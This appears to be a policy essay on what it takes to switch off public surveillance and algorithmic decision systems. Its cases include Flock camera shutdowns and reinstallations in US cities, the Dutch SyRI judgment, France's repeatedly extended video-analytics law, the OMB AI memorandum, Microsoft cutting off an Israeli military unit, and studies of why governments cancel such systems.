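| Sense of "off" | What has stopped | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Users locked out | Officials' searches and alerts | Recording and storage |
| Collection stopped | New recordings | Searches of old recordings and of other agencies' data |
| Equipment removed | Any chance of restarting the same device | Use of stored recordings; installation of a new device |
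| Stored data out of reach | Searches and other uses of past recordings | New recordings |

When the Los Angeles police let their agreement with Flock lapse in June 2026, they locked their users out of data from the 138 cameras Flock operated in the city. But the data stayed in Flock's cloud, and a new contract would make it available again, according to *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The lockout therefore did little for drivers whose movements were in the data.

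Evanston deactivated its 19 license plate cameras on 26 August 2025, but its contract ran for another month, and its police could still search plates that other agencies had recorded.

Removing the equipment goes further but can also be incomplete. Henrico County, Virginia, ended its contract with Flock in October 2026, and its work crews later took down more than 120 cameras. TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county* reports that the crews left the poles standing because they considered Flock responsible for removing them.

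Switching off a camera does not delete the images it has already recorded. If a camera stops on 1 March and the supplier deletes images after 30 days, the last ones are deleted on 31 March. Copies that an officer has saved in a case file stay longer. Some contracts also let the supplier keep part of the data. The agreement that Flock Safety proposed to Berkeley, California, in 2026 gave the company a permanent licence to use "anonymized" data, even after the contract ended. In *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the Berkeley Police Accountability Board objected that a record of places and times is often enough to re-identify a driver. Flock has since revised its standard terms, which it says in *Building on Trust* now clarify what it must delete when a contract ends.

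A council that votes to "turn off the cameras" should therefore say which of the four it wants and by what date. If it asks only that police stop using the system, changing the passwords could satisfy the vote while the cameras keep recording.

### Six conditions for making a stop last

To switch a system off and keep it off, a deploying body needs:

- to know where the system runs;
- a command that reaches every device;
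- physical access to the devices;
- a contract that allows it to use the command or the access;
- nothing that turns the system back on;
- an independent way to confirm that the system is off.

A city needs only one way to switch off a camera, either a command sent to it or physical access to unplug it. Having both is safer because either can fail.

### Knowing where the system runs

A city usually has a list of the cameras it pays for, but other owners may have cameras on the same network, and those keep running when the council cancels the police contract. Flock also sells to private customers, and some school districts own cameras. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told Rogelberg that police could make immigration-related searches through school cameras. Flock denies that its contracts contain loopholes allowing this.

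A city also needs to know who can search its data. In Mountain View, California, police discovered in early 2026 that a statewide search feature had been active on 29 of their 30 cameras since installation. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, more than 250 agencies had used it to make about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The police chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February. Until the discovery, the department could not have chosen to cut off those agencies, because it didn't know they had access.

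ShotSpotter makes this condition harder to meet. It detects gunfire with microphones on roofs and poles, and its supplier, SoundThinking, generally keeps their exact positions secret, even from the police who pay for the service. A city that does not know where the microphones are cannot send a crew to unplug them, as it could with a camera on a known pole. In 2024 WIRED and South Side Weekly reported on internal emails suggesting that the company had kept providing gunshot data to police in cities where its contracts had ended.

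### A command that reaches every device

In October 2025, officials in Eugene, Oregon, ordered Flock to turn off the city's 57 cameras. Weeks later, a resident, Ky Fireside, checked an online portal and saw that the system was still collecting data. The portal showed plates from nearly 8,500 vehicles in the previous 30 days. Fireside alerted officials on 3 December, and police ended the contract two days later.

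The Record reports that at least one camera was still active, while the Berkeley board writes that Flock had reactivated it. If the camera never stopped, the order to switch it off failed to reach it, but if Flock reactivated it, the order worked and something later reversed it. Eugene's police auditor opened an investigation.

Fireside said that the city could not itself control when the cameras ran, so it had to ask Flock. When Verona asked about its three cameras, a Flock employee was unsure whether anyone could disable them remotely, according to emails described in 404 Media's *Flock 'Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment'*. The EU's AI Act will require a stop function, but that function would help a city in this position only if it stopped the cameras as well as the software on an officer's screen.

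A shutdown command must be very reliable to stop every camera in a large network. If the command works on each camera 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all cameras in a network of 57 stop is 0.99⁵⁷, or about 56%. A city that sends the command once without checking that it worked would leave at least one camera running about 44% of the time.

### Physical access

Plymouth's council voted on 22 September 2026 to stop using its 16 permanent Flock cameras. Police suspended their own accounts the next morning and notified Flock, then sent a formal cancellation by post and email. Apart from some contact with a local representative, they heard nothing back. After more than a week, the police chief, Eric Fadden, had staff disconnect the power cords (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, had a personal interest because police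 had wrongly stopped him and his wife in June after tracking them with Flock cameras. He checked two of Plymouth's cameras and found both unplugged.

Other cameras are harder to disconnect. According to an installation guide in City of Everett's *Flock Group Inc. 6/7/2024* (2024), a contract file from Washington state, Flock's mains adapter has no ordinary plug, because anyone could pull one out. An electrician must wire it directly into the supply. The supply must also be constant, so the city cannot put the camera on a timer. These rules protect the camera from vandals but also make it harder for the city to cut the power. Solar-powered cameras have no mains supply to cut.

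In September 2020 San Diego's mayor, Kevin Faulconer, ordered the city to turn off the cameras on about 3,000 "smart" streetlights until it had rules for surveillance. The city could lock users out, but the cameras reportedly shared a power supply with the lamps, so cutting the power, the simplest physical way to stop collection, would have left the streets dark. In November 2026 the council voted unanimously to shut off the city's Flock plate readers, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

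The cities of Evanston, Verona and Dayton, Ohio, covered their cameras with plastic bags, and a constable in Hood County, Texas, unplugged and covered his. A bag blocks the view even if the camera still has power and a connection, so it works when nobody knows how to disable the device. But anyone with a ladder can take it off, and it would do little to stop a microphone.

### A contract that allows the city to act

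Staff in Verona could have reached their cameras with a ladder, but they were unsure whether they had the right to take them down. The council had voted in autumn 2025 not to renew its Flock contract, which ran out in December. Flock objected to the city removing the equipment, and one of its work orders scheduled the cameras for maintenance instead of removal. Staff read the contract and decided covering the cameras was the safest choice. According to *Verona has waited months for Flock cameras to come down* (Holmes, 2026), removal was due to begin in early February 2026.

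Flock explained that Verona had chosen not to renew its contract rather than cancelling it early. This is a weak explanation if Verona's contract resembled one in the Law Insider contract database, which requires Flock to remove its hardware at no extra cost when the agreement expires.

Another clause, in Law Insider's *Flock Hardware Sample Clauses*, bars an agency from removing, altering or taking control of most Flock hardware. If the agency does so, Flock can end the agreement immediately. A city that already wants to leave would not mind that, but it might worry that Flock could also claim damages for the breach.

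Everett's contract requires Flock to remove its hardware within a "commercially reasonable" time but sets no date. It also renews automatically for at least a year unless one side gives 30 days' notice. If a term ends on 7 June, a city that decides to leave in mid-May has missed the deadline. The city can end the contract early for a serious breach, but Flock then has 30 days to prevent this by fixing the breach.

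The agreement proposed to Berkeley had a similar rule and no clause letting the city leave without cause. Flock could end the contract if a scandal in Berkeley threatened the company's reputation. The agreement also capped Flock's liability at a year's fees, which the board put at about $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme.

Cambridge ended its contract with Flock because the company had installed two cameras after the city ordered a halt. Flock's representative said at the hearing that the company had already taken them down. Under terms like Berkeley's, that might have counted as correcting the breach.

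Courts have had little chance to decide who may remove a camera. The Berkeley board lists three recent cases in California: the state attorney general's suit against the city of El Cajon, a suit over outside searches of Oakland's data, and a class action against Flock. All three concern data sharing or privacy, so their outcomes may not help a city that wants to remove equipment it doesn't own.

### Nothing that turns the system back on

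Cambridge took its 16 cameras offline on 21 October 2025, the day after the council's vote. In late November, Flock's technicians installed two new ones. The company blamed a "preexisting work order", according to Cambridge Day, and the city responded that someone should have cancelled the order when the cameras went offline. Flock had also reportedly reinstalled cameras in Evanston after that city's shutdown, which is why officials there covered the cameras with bags.

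In Grass Valley, California, an automated process led to plate-reading cameras being replaced after police had removed them. Police announced on 11 August 2026 that they would stop using plate readers, and took the cameras down themselves. According to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*, Flock's maintenance software registered that the cameras were offline, classified them as broken and generated orders to replace them. A crew then installed new ones. Flock said the city had removed the old cameras before the company finished processing the cancellation. Police said they had sent notices by email and certified mail and received no reply.

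Software like this keeps a network running by treating every camera that stops responding as a fault. It cannot distinguish a camera that a city has deliberately switched off from one that has failed, unless somebody records the city's decision in the same system. Until then, disconnecting a camera may bring a repair crew.

Flock's explanation fits less well in Dayton, Minnesota (not the Ohio city). The council suspended its cameras on 25 August 2026. The city says police learned of a maintenance order on 17 September and told Flock the next day not to carry it out, but Flock reinstalled two cameras, according to *Flock ignores Minnesota city's orders not to reinstall AI surveillance cameras* (Tom's Hardware).

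Feder (2026), in *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged*, reports that on 4 November, six weeks after Plymouth notified Flock of its decision, a contractor replaced one of the cameras that police had unplugged. The contractor told Feder that the camera was "broken". The police chief had not known about the work and sent staff to the site.

Verona's mayor believes that Flock left the city's cameras up deliberately. Carelessness could explain these cases just as well, if the staff who handle cancellations and the software that orders repairs use different records. But Cambridge ended its contract over an old work order in December 2025, so Flock knew by then the problems such an order could cause. Its failure to prevent similar reinstallations in three more cities the following year is hard to excuse, even if nobody intended them.

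### An independent way to confirm that it is off

Residents and a journalist discovered several of these failures before officials did. Fireside found the active camera in Eugene, residents of Grass Valley saw the crew at work, and Feder came across the contractor in Plymouth. Cambridge learned about the new cameras from Flock. None of these cities appears to have had a routine check that would have caught the problem.

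Eugene's portal was useful because it showed that the cameras were still reading plates. A count of zero would have been weaker evidence, because either the cameras or the portal's reporting could have stopped. The supplier also controls other evidence. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union notes that Flock's February 2026 terms call the customer the owner of the data but let the company decide how and when the customer can access it.

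A city can check whether the cameras are off without relying on the supplier's word. Staff can inspect every power connection, or drive a car with a known plate past each camera and ask another police force on the network to search for it. Finding the car proves that a camera is on, but finding nothing is less conclusive because the other force may have lost access to the city's data.

Staff need to check every camera. If one of 57 is still running, a random check of ten has only an 18% chance of including it. Staff also need to return later, because a camera that was off in October can be back on in November.

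Putting bags over cameras is more useful for reassuring the public than for switching the cameras off. Dayton, Ohio, said that its 72 fixed Flock cameras were already inactive when workers covered them, and that the bags were meant to reassure residents. Anyone walking past could see that a covered camera was not photographing traffic, without having to trust the city or the company.

### Terms and features that would help

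A city has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, so it should negotiate the exit terms then. The Berkeley board asked for the right to end the contract on reasonable notice, written proof that Flock had deleted the city's data, and a requirement that Flock get consent before changing who can search that data. Failures in other cities suggest further terms and design features.

| Condition | Contract term | Design feature |
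|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the system runs | The supplier keeps a current list of devices and of everyone who can search their data | A visible identification number on each device |
| A command that reaches every device | The city can issue the command itself | Each device reports back when it has stopped |
| Physical access | The city may cover, disconnect or take down devices without penalty | A locked switch and a power supply separate from streetlights |
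| A contract that allows action | The city can leave without proving a breach, and the supplier pays for each day it is late removing equipment | Mountings that a city electrician can open without damaging the device |
| Nothing that turns it back on | A stop cancels all work orders, and new work needs the city's written consent | Maintenance software that blocks repairs at closed sites |
| Independent confirmation | An outside inspector can examine devices and logs | A shutter that people can see from the street |

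A city could also set each camera to record only while it holds a digital permit that the city renews every month. If the city stopped renewing the permits, the cameras would stop even if no shutdown command reached them, and a replacement camera would not work without its own permit. In Eugene, a missed order would then have left a camera running for at most a month. But a mistake or a computer failure at the city could also stop every camera.

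### A switch that outsiders could trigger

People who want the cameras gone have already disabled some by force. In Minnesota, someone stole all eight of Winona's Flock cameras in August 2026, and thieves and vandals took or damaged six of Duluth's nine, according to Sahan Journal. A remote switch could let an intruder disable all of a city's cameras at once, such as just before a robbery. The risk is realistic. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Cambridge's council of at least 35 cases of stolen Flock passwords, and the Berkeley board reports that researchers found 67 Flock cameras streaming to the open internet without a password.

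Requiring two officials to approve a shutdown makes an attack harder, but it also makes a legitimate stop harder if one of them is away. Suppose that each official is available 95% of the time, and that an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one official's credentials:

| Who must approve | Chance that a legitimate stop can go ahead | Chance that an attacker can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
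| One official | 95% | 1% |
| Two out of two | 90.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two out of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Letting any two of three officials approve the stop works better on both counts than relying on a single official. The figures are valid only if the three officials are independent, and they would not be if they all fell for the same fraudulent email or attended the same conference. Each city should also have its own credentials, so that an intruder who breaks into one city's account cannot switch off the whole network.

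How easy a system should be to switch off depends on how much harm a false stop would do. If an intruder switches off license plate cameras, police miss alerts until they notice and restart them, so a city can reasonably make the cameras easy to stop and hard to restart. An alarm and a log of every stop would limit the damage. A false stop in software that pays benefits could leave people without money for food, so a welfare office needs stricter approval for a full shutdown and a way to keep paying people while the software is off.

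## Who can order a stop, and how stops come about

City councils ended many of the plate-camera programmes, but courts, legislatures, central government offices and suppliers can also stop prediction and surveillance systems. They act for different reasons and affect different parts of a system. A court can strike down the law a system relies on but leave its data in place, and a supplier can close an account even if no judge has ruled on whether the surveillance was lawful.

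### A Dutch court strikes down SyRI

The Dutch government used *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. SyRI had a specific legal basis from January 2014. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and other bodies could form an alliance and ask the minister of social affairs to link their files. In practice they used SyRI only in what officials called problem districts.

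The judgment of The Hague District Court (2020) describes how the system worked. An agency replaced names with codes, and a risk model gave points for suspicious facts, with more points for less probable ones. The state gave the example of a person who claimed social assistance as a single householder but also received a healthcare allowance for married couples. People whose points reached a preset threshold became potential hits. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then examined the decoded data and selected people to report as worth investigating, and nobody had to tell these people about the report.

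Several civil rights groups sued the state in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The court accepted much of the government's case, including that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the sums involved were large enough to create a pressing social need. The claimants had argued that the SyRI projects had not produced results, but the court found that the state did not have to prove the system's effectiveness beforehand. The court's reason for ruling against SyRI was therefore not that it made too many mistakes. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) write in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of residents, but the judgment contains no such finding. They may have confused SyRI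 with the childcare benefits affair.

The government lost on proportionality, which requires a fair balance between a law's purpose and its intrusion into private life. The court could not conclude that the law struck this balance because it knew too little about the system. The state described the model as a simple decision tree, but neither the legislation nor the state's evidence showed how officials had built or validated it. A person named in a risk report therefore had no way to contest it. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud to poverty or an immigration background, and could not tell whether anything in the design prevented this.

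The government also relied on the analysts, who checked for false positives and false negatives. The court found this check insufficient because the public could not know how the analysts made their final selection. No independent party assessed a project as a whole before it began. Each participating body judged whether its own data were necessary, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

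The court's order was narrower than its reasoning. The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding for the claimant groups and the people whose interests they represent. It refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy all the data, and it left in force a separate provision that lets public bodies exchange data to fight fraud. The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

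The lawsuit may have led Rotterdam and other municipalities to stop using SyRI in 2019, before the judgment. Privacy First's *SyRI risk profiling* says it did, but Privacy First was one of the claimants and has an interest in crediting the lawsuit. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began to review its own fraud systems after the ruling.

Similar profiling nevertheless continued. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that public bodies had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods for projects that combined data such as water use, debts and relationships. The committee that had advised on SyRI was coordinating the projects, which lawyers and campaigners from the original case considered a slightly adapted SyRI. The minister, Carola Schouten, responded by announcing an external review. A judgment against one named system cannot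 by itself stop officials from using a similar method on a different legal basis, so someone has to keep monitoring them.

### France's experiment keeps being extended

France's parliament set an end date for its algorithmic video surveillance before the system started. A law of May 2023, passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, allowed the surveillance at sporting, recreational and cultural events as an experiment until 31 March 2025. The software analyses camera images for possible signs of danger, such as an unusual crowd movement.

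| Measure | New end date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olympics law, May 2023 | 31 March 2025 | In force |
| Amendment to a transport security bill, 2025 | 31 December 2027 | Struck down on 24 April 2025 |
| Law for the 2030 Winter Games | 31 December 2027 | In force until replaced |
| RIPOST law, July 2026 | 31 December 2030 | In force |

Pauget, a member of the lower house, introduced the first extension as an amendment that would also have postponed the deadline for the government's evaluation report by almost three years. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, removed the amendment because it had no link, even an indirect one, to the original transport bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The original permission had expired by then, so the experiment had no legal basis until the Winter Games law revived it. No majority had voted for this legal stop,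 which resulted from the end date and a procedural mistake.

Official evaluations were inconclusive. The Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and leaned towards an extension. In the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 2 février 2026* (2026), a speaker quoted an assessment that performance varied by use and that results for crowd movements were still uncertain.

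Supporters blamed the weak evidence on the short trial. One speaker in a committee of the Assemblée nationale argued for continuing it for that reason, but added that an experiment is not meant to go on forever. The argument is partly reasonable, since the law's first end date came only about 22 months after it passed, and the software could run only around particular events. But a longer trial produces better evidence only if someone decides in advance what to measure and which result would end it. The 2030 end date makes the permitted period about four times as long as the original.

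The government restored its extension to 2030 through an amendment to the RIPOST bill, a public-order measure that also covers rave parties and drug fines. The ecologist group tried unsuccessfully to keep the 2027 date. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown the system to be effective. Parliament adopted the law on 21 July 2026, according to RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026).

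The new law also lets police use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, as well as at events, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). An authorisation can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature, a digital rights group that opposes the technology, expects near-permanent use in some places. The government's amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, requires officials to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer hold, but the officials who judged a place to be at risk may be slow to decide that the risk has passed.

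These changes weaken the case for calling the system an experiment. Data from concerts and football matches provide little information about months of continuous use outside a public building, so the earlier evaluation becomes less relevant to the next decision each time lawmakers widen the law.

### A compliance deadline for American agencies

A government can also allow continued use only under certain conditions. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21 on agencies' use of AI. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Many prediction and surveillance systems qualify, but the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

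An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give the people it affects a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

The main exception is that an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB, and can revoke them. Small pilot projects can also be exempt for a limited time.

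A rule like this applies to hundreds of systems at once, and nobody harmed by them has to sue first. But like the AI Act's duty to suspend, it largely leaves the agency to judge itself. The officer who decides whether a stop would obstruct critical operations works for the agency that wants to keep using the system, and an agency that depends on a system can more easily argue that stopping it would be disruptive. If an outside body decided each waiver, decisions would take longer, but the agency would have less influence over them.

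An executive rule can also change with the administration. A 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration told agencies to stop using non-compliant systems by 1 December 2024. M-25-21 replaced it and moved the deadline back by 16 months. A statute would have been harder to change, though legislators can postpone deadlines too, as they did in France.

### What happens if nobody decides

Under a sunset clause in France's law, the permission ends unless parliament renews it. Most systems instead keep running until someone stops them. High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, for example, may continue until a duty to suspend them arises or an authority intervenes. The American memorandum combines the two approaches. A system must stop at a deadline if it does not comply, but can otherwise continue indefinitely.

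The choice of rule matters most when a legislature cannot reach a decision. Let r be the chance that it votes to keep a system at a scheduled review and s the chance that it votes to stop it. In all other cases it makes no decision. If the chances stay the same, a system's probability of surviving k reviews is:

with a sunset clause: rᵏ

without one: (1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose a legislature's reviews of the system end in a vote to keep it 50% of the time, a vote to stop it 10% of the time, and no decision 40% of the time.

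| Rule | Still permitted after one review | Still permitted after three |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless renewed | 50% | 12.5% |
| Continues unless stopped | 90% | 72.9% |

The legislators hold the same opinions under both rules, so the difference comes entirely from the reviews in which they do nothing. If a government can nearly always find a majority for renewal, r is close to 1 and a sunset clause changes little. This is roughly what happened in France, where the only lapse followed a drafting error.

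A sunset clause also puts the burden on a system's supporters, who must gather evidence and find time on the parliamentary calendar to renew it. SyRI's opponents, by contrast, had to bring a lawsuit that took almost two years. A sunset clause is therefore most useful for systems whose benefits are uncertain and whose harms fall on people with little political influence. The Sénat found that the evidence justified neither permanence nor abandonment. In that situation the default should apply, and under the original law the default was to stop.

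If software both scores risk and pays benefits, a legislature could let only the risk-scoring part expire, so that a parliamentary crisis would not interrupt payments. Frequent renewals can become a formality, particularly if the agency that wants to keep using the system also writes the evaluation.

A law could make it harder to renew a system automatically. It could require an independent evaluation to be published months before the vote. Parliament usually extends the period and widens the permitted uses in one vote, and the law could forbid this, though a later parliament can always change the law. It could also limit the number of extensions, so that an experiment eventually has to end or become an ordinary policy, with a full debate.

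### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli military unit

Suppliers can act without waiting for a deadline. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Much of the archive was reportedly in a data centre in the Netherlands.

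Microsoft hired an outside law firm to help investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators had not read the customer's data, but Microsoft's own business records supported parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military, such as cybersecurity.

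The cut-off came within two months of the first report, much faster than the Dutch court case, but the archive had apparently gone by then. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could withdraw its own services, but it could not stop the unit from intercepting calls or using recordings stored elsewhere.

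A quicker cut-off might have trapped the data on Microsoft's servers, leaving the company with an archive of private conversations that it had promised its customer not to read. Deleting the recordings would have protected the people in them from any further use of the material, but it could also have destroyed evidence of how the surveillance worked.

### Should a private company hold the switch?

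The best reason to let a supplier decide is that the people under surveillance may have nobody else to turn to. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank do not vote in Israeli national elections and could hardly challenge a secret military archive in court. Microsoft was technically able to act, and its published terms prohibited this use. A company that knowingly continues to host unlawful surveillance also shares responsibility for it, so it seems reasonable to let the company withdraw.

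However, Microsoft's managers are unelected, and the people affected by their decisions cannot vote them out. The company acted after press reports and protests by some of its own employees. If another unit had done the same thing and nothing had leaked, it might have kept its account. A customer that loses a service has no automatic right to a hearing before an impartial body, even if the company has misunderstood the facts.

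Outsiders may also try to control whether a system keeps running, and the power to stop an abusive surveillance programme can also interrupt the work of a court or a hospital. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had not stopped providing services to the court, but the episode still alarmed European governments that rely on American cloud companies.

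Powerful customers can negotiate contracts that limit a supplier's power to restrict them. The *Guardian* and its partners reported in October 2025 that Israel's Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon prevents the companies from restricting how the government uses their cloud services, even if that use breaks the companies' terms. A small city dealing with a camera supplier usually lacks this bargaining power. Supplier control may therefore restrain weak customers more than strong ones, even though strong ones can do more harm.

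These objections are reasons not to rely on the company as the main safeguard and to limit how it acts, but they do not justify forcing it to serve every customer. A supplier could publish its prohibited uses, give reasons when it cuts off a customer, and let an independent body review the decision promptly. It could suspend the disputed surveillance service while keeping unrelated essential services running, and preserve a record for investigators without giving the customer continued access to the data. The customer could still move to a less scrupulous supplier, so a court or legislature would still have to deal with the surveillance itself.

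### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

Two studies have looked for patterns across many cancellations. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or ruled out. They asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites, mostly in 2020. They also interviewed 23 people and studied 12 cases in detail, including SyRI, Australia's Robodebt and HART, which Durham police stopped using in 2020.

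Only 31 of the 61 cases involved a system already in use when it ended. Another nine systems ended after a pilot or test, and three ended during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. More than half of the cases (32) concerned policing and law, and 12 concerned fraud in welfare and benefits.

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced a decision, so one case can appear in several rows:

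| Factor | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government concern about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision on procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
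| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per case. Governments cited doubts about a system's effectiveness more than twice as often as their own concerns about privacy or fairness. This does not prove that they cared less about rights, because an agency may find it easier to admit that software performed badly than that it discriminated, particularly if someone might sue. Withdrawal by a company was the least common named factor, so the Microsoft case is an unusual kind of stop.

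Outside pressure was common in the 31 cases where a system was already in use. Seventeen involved investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge. Some cases involved both, and Redden and colleagues stress that the factors worked together. For example, a journalist's report may prompt a review, which may give a lawyer the documents for a lawsuit. We therefore can't tell from these counts which factor was decisive.

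### How 40 campaigns developed

Johnson and colleagues studied campaigns against algorithms, including some that failed. They began with cases they knew, searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts and looked for more examples outside the United States and Europe. They chose 40 systems with enough public documentation to reconstruct a timeline, and stopped adding cases when no new themes appeared. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems and were still using the other 16.

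The researchers read news articles, court papers and other public sources, and grouped the events into six phases:

1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists or causes harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public knew.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate the effect of a proposed formula for allocating care.
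3. Dissemination: critics take the evidence to a wider audience through the press, protests or social media.
4. Dialogue: the owner answers the criticism, sometimes by denying it and later retracting the denial.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a public authority ends it.
6. Death: the owner winds the system down, and people may seek redress for past decisions.

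Campaigns can repeat or skip phases, or go through some of them very quickly. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press investigation, although the project had been running for four years.

Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to stop, though an owner facing a hostile press and a senator's questions may have little real choice. Stops ordered by courts or executive agencies took much longer, often several years, and cost more. After an algorithm cut home care budgets in Idaho, lawyers for the people affected spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. New laws banning a specific kind of system worked faster than lawsuits under older laws.

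Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether and how quickly an owner abandoned a system:

| Factor | Pattern in the cases |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | Consumer products fell faster than systems used on people who did not know about them |
| Declared purpose | Critics could campaign against a purpose, such as cutting care, once the owner had stated it |
| Dependencies | Stand-alone chatbots were easier to drop than software built into other processes |
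| Public notice | Early notice sometimes led owners to abandon a system before it did harm |
| Access for auditors | Independent tests were powerful, but outsiders often could not run them |
| Visible criticism | Press coverage and viral posts sped up owners' responses |
| Law and oversight | Specific bans worked faster than lawsuits, and suppliers often escaped liability |

Several of these factors disadvantage people whom police or welfare offices score in secret. They may not know that a system exists, they cannot test it, and the agency may have built its procedures around it. When American courts struck down formulas for allocating home care, officials had to hurry to create another way to assess people. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise owners to plan and budget for a backup in advance, which would also make it harder to argue that a system has become impossible to stop.

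### What publicly known cases cannot show

Neither study shows how often governments stop harmful systems. Nobody has a complete list of the systems in use, so we can't calculate what share of them the 61 cancellations represent. Johnson and colleagues chose cases that had left a good public record, and a campaign that failed in its first month may have left almost no record, so their 24 out of 40 can't be taken as a 60% success rate for campaigns.

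Relying on public sources also exaggerates the role of publicity. Suppose agencies cancel 1,000 systems, 100 after press investigations and 900 quietly. If researchers find all 100 publicised cases and 5% of the quiet ones, press investigations will have preceded 69% of the 145 cancellations in their sample, but only 10% of all cancellations. The same bias would affect any study that finds its cases through news reports and campaigners.

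A further difficulty is that all of Redden and colleagues' 61 cases ended in a cancellation, pause or ban. They found critical media investigations in 24 of them, but systems that survived may have attracted just as much criticism. Johnson and colleagues can compare abandoned systems to some extent with 16 that survived, but those 16 were not a random sample and may differ from the abandoned ones in many other ways. Johnson and colleagues also counted a system as abandoned if just one of its users had dropped it. They therefore included the crime-forecasting program PredPol, even though dozens of American police departments had contracts for it.

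Public explanations may also leave out the real motive. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts influenced some decisions, and few owners explained their decisions. A public register of systems would help with these problems if it recorded when each system began and ended, who ordered the stop and why. Researchers could then compare systems that attracted criticism with similar ones that did not, and count the cancellations that journalists missed.

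## What stopping costs and what it leaves behind

Even a complete register of cancelled systems would not show whether each cancellation was worthwhile. Stopping a system can prevent harm, but the agency may lose something useful, its staff may no longer be able to do the work by hand, and the system's errors may stay in the agency's files. All three problems depend on how long the system has been running.

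### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

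Collingridge's example was the car. Manufacturers could easily have changed its design in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution that millions of cars would cause. By the time everyone could see the pollution, decades later, whole economies depended on cars. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates this as a choice between two strategies for controlling a technology that both fail. Predicting its effects fails because the predictions are unreliable, and waiting for the effects fails because the technology has become rigid by then.

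Collingridge looked for ways to keep technologies easy to change, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply, and can undo it before it does much damage. He therefore favoured options with low fixed costs, and preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure.

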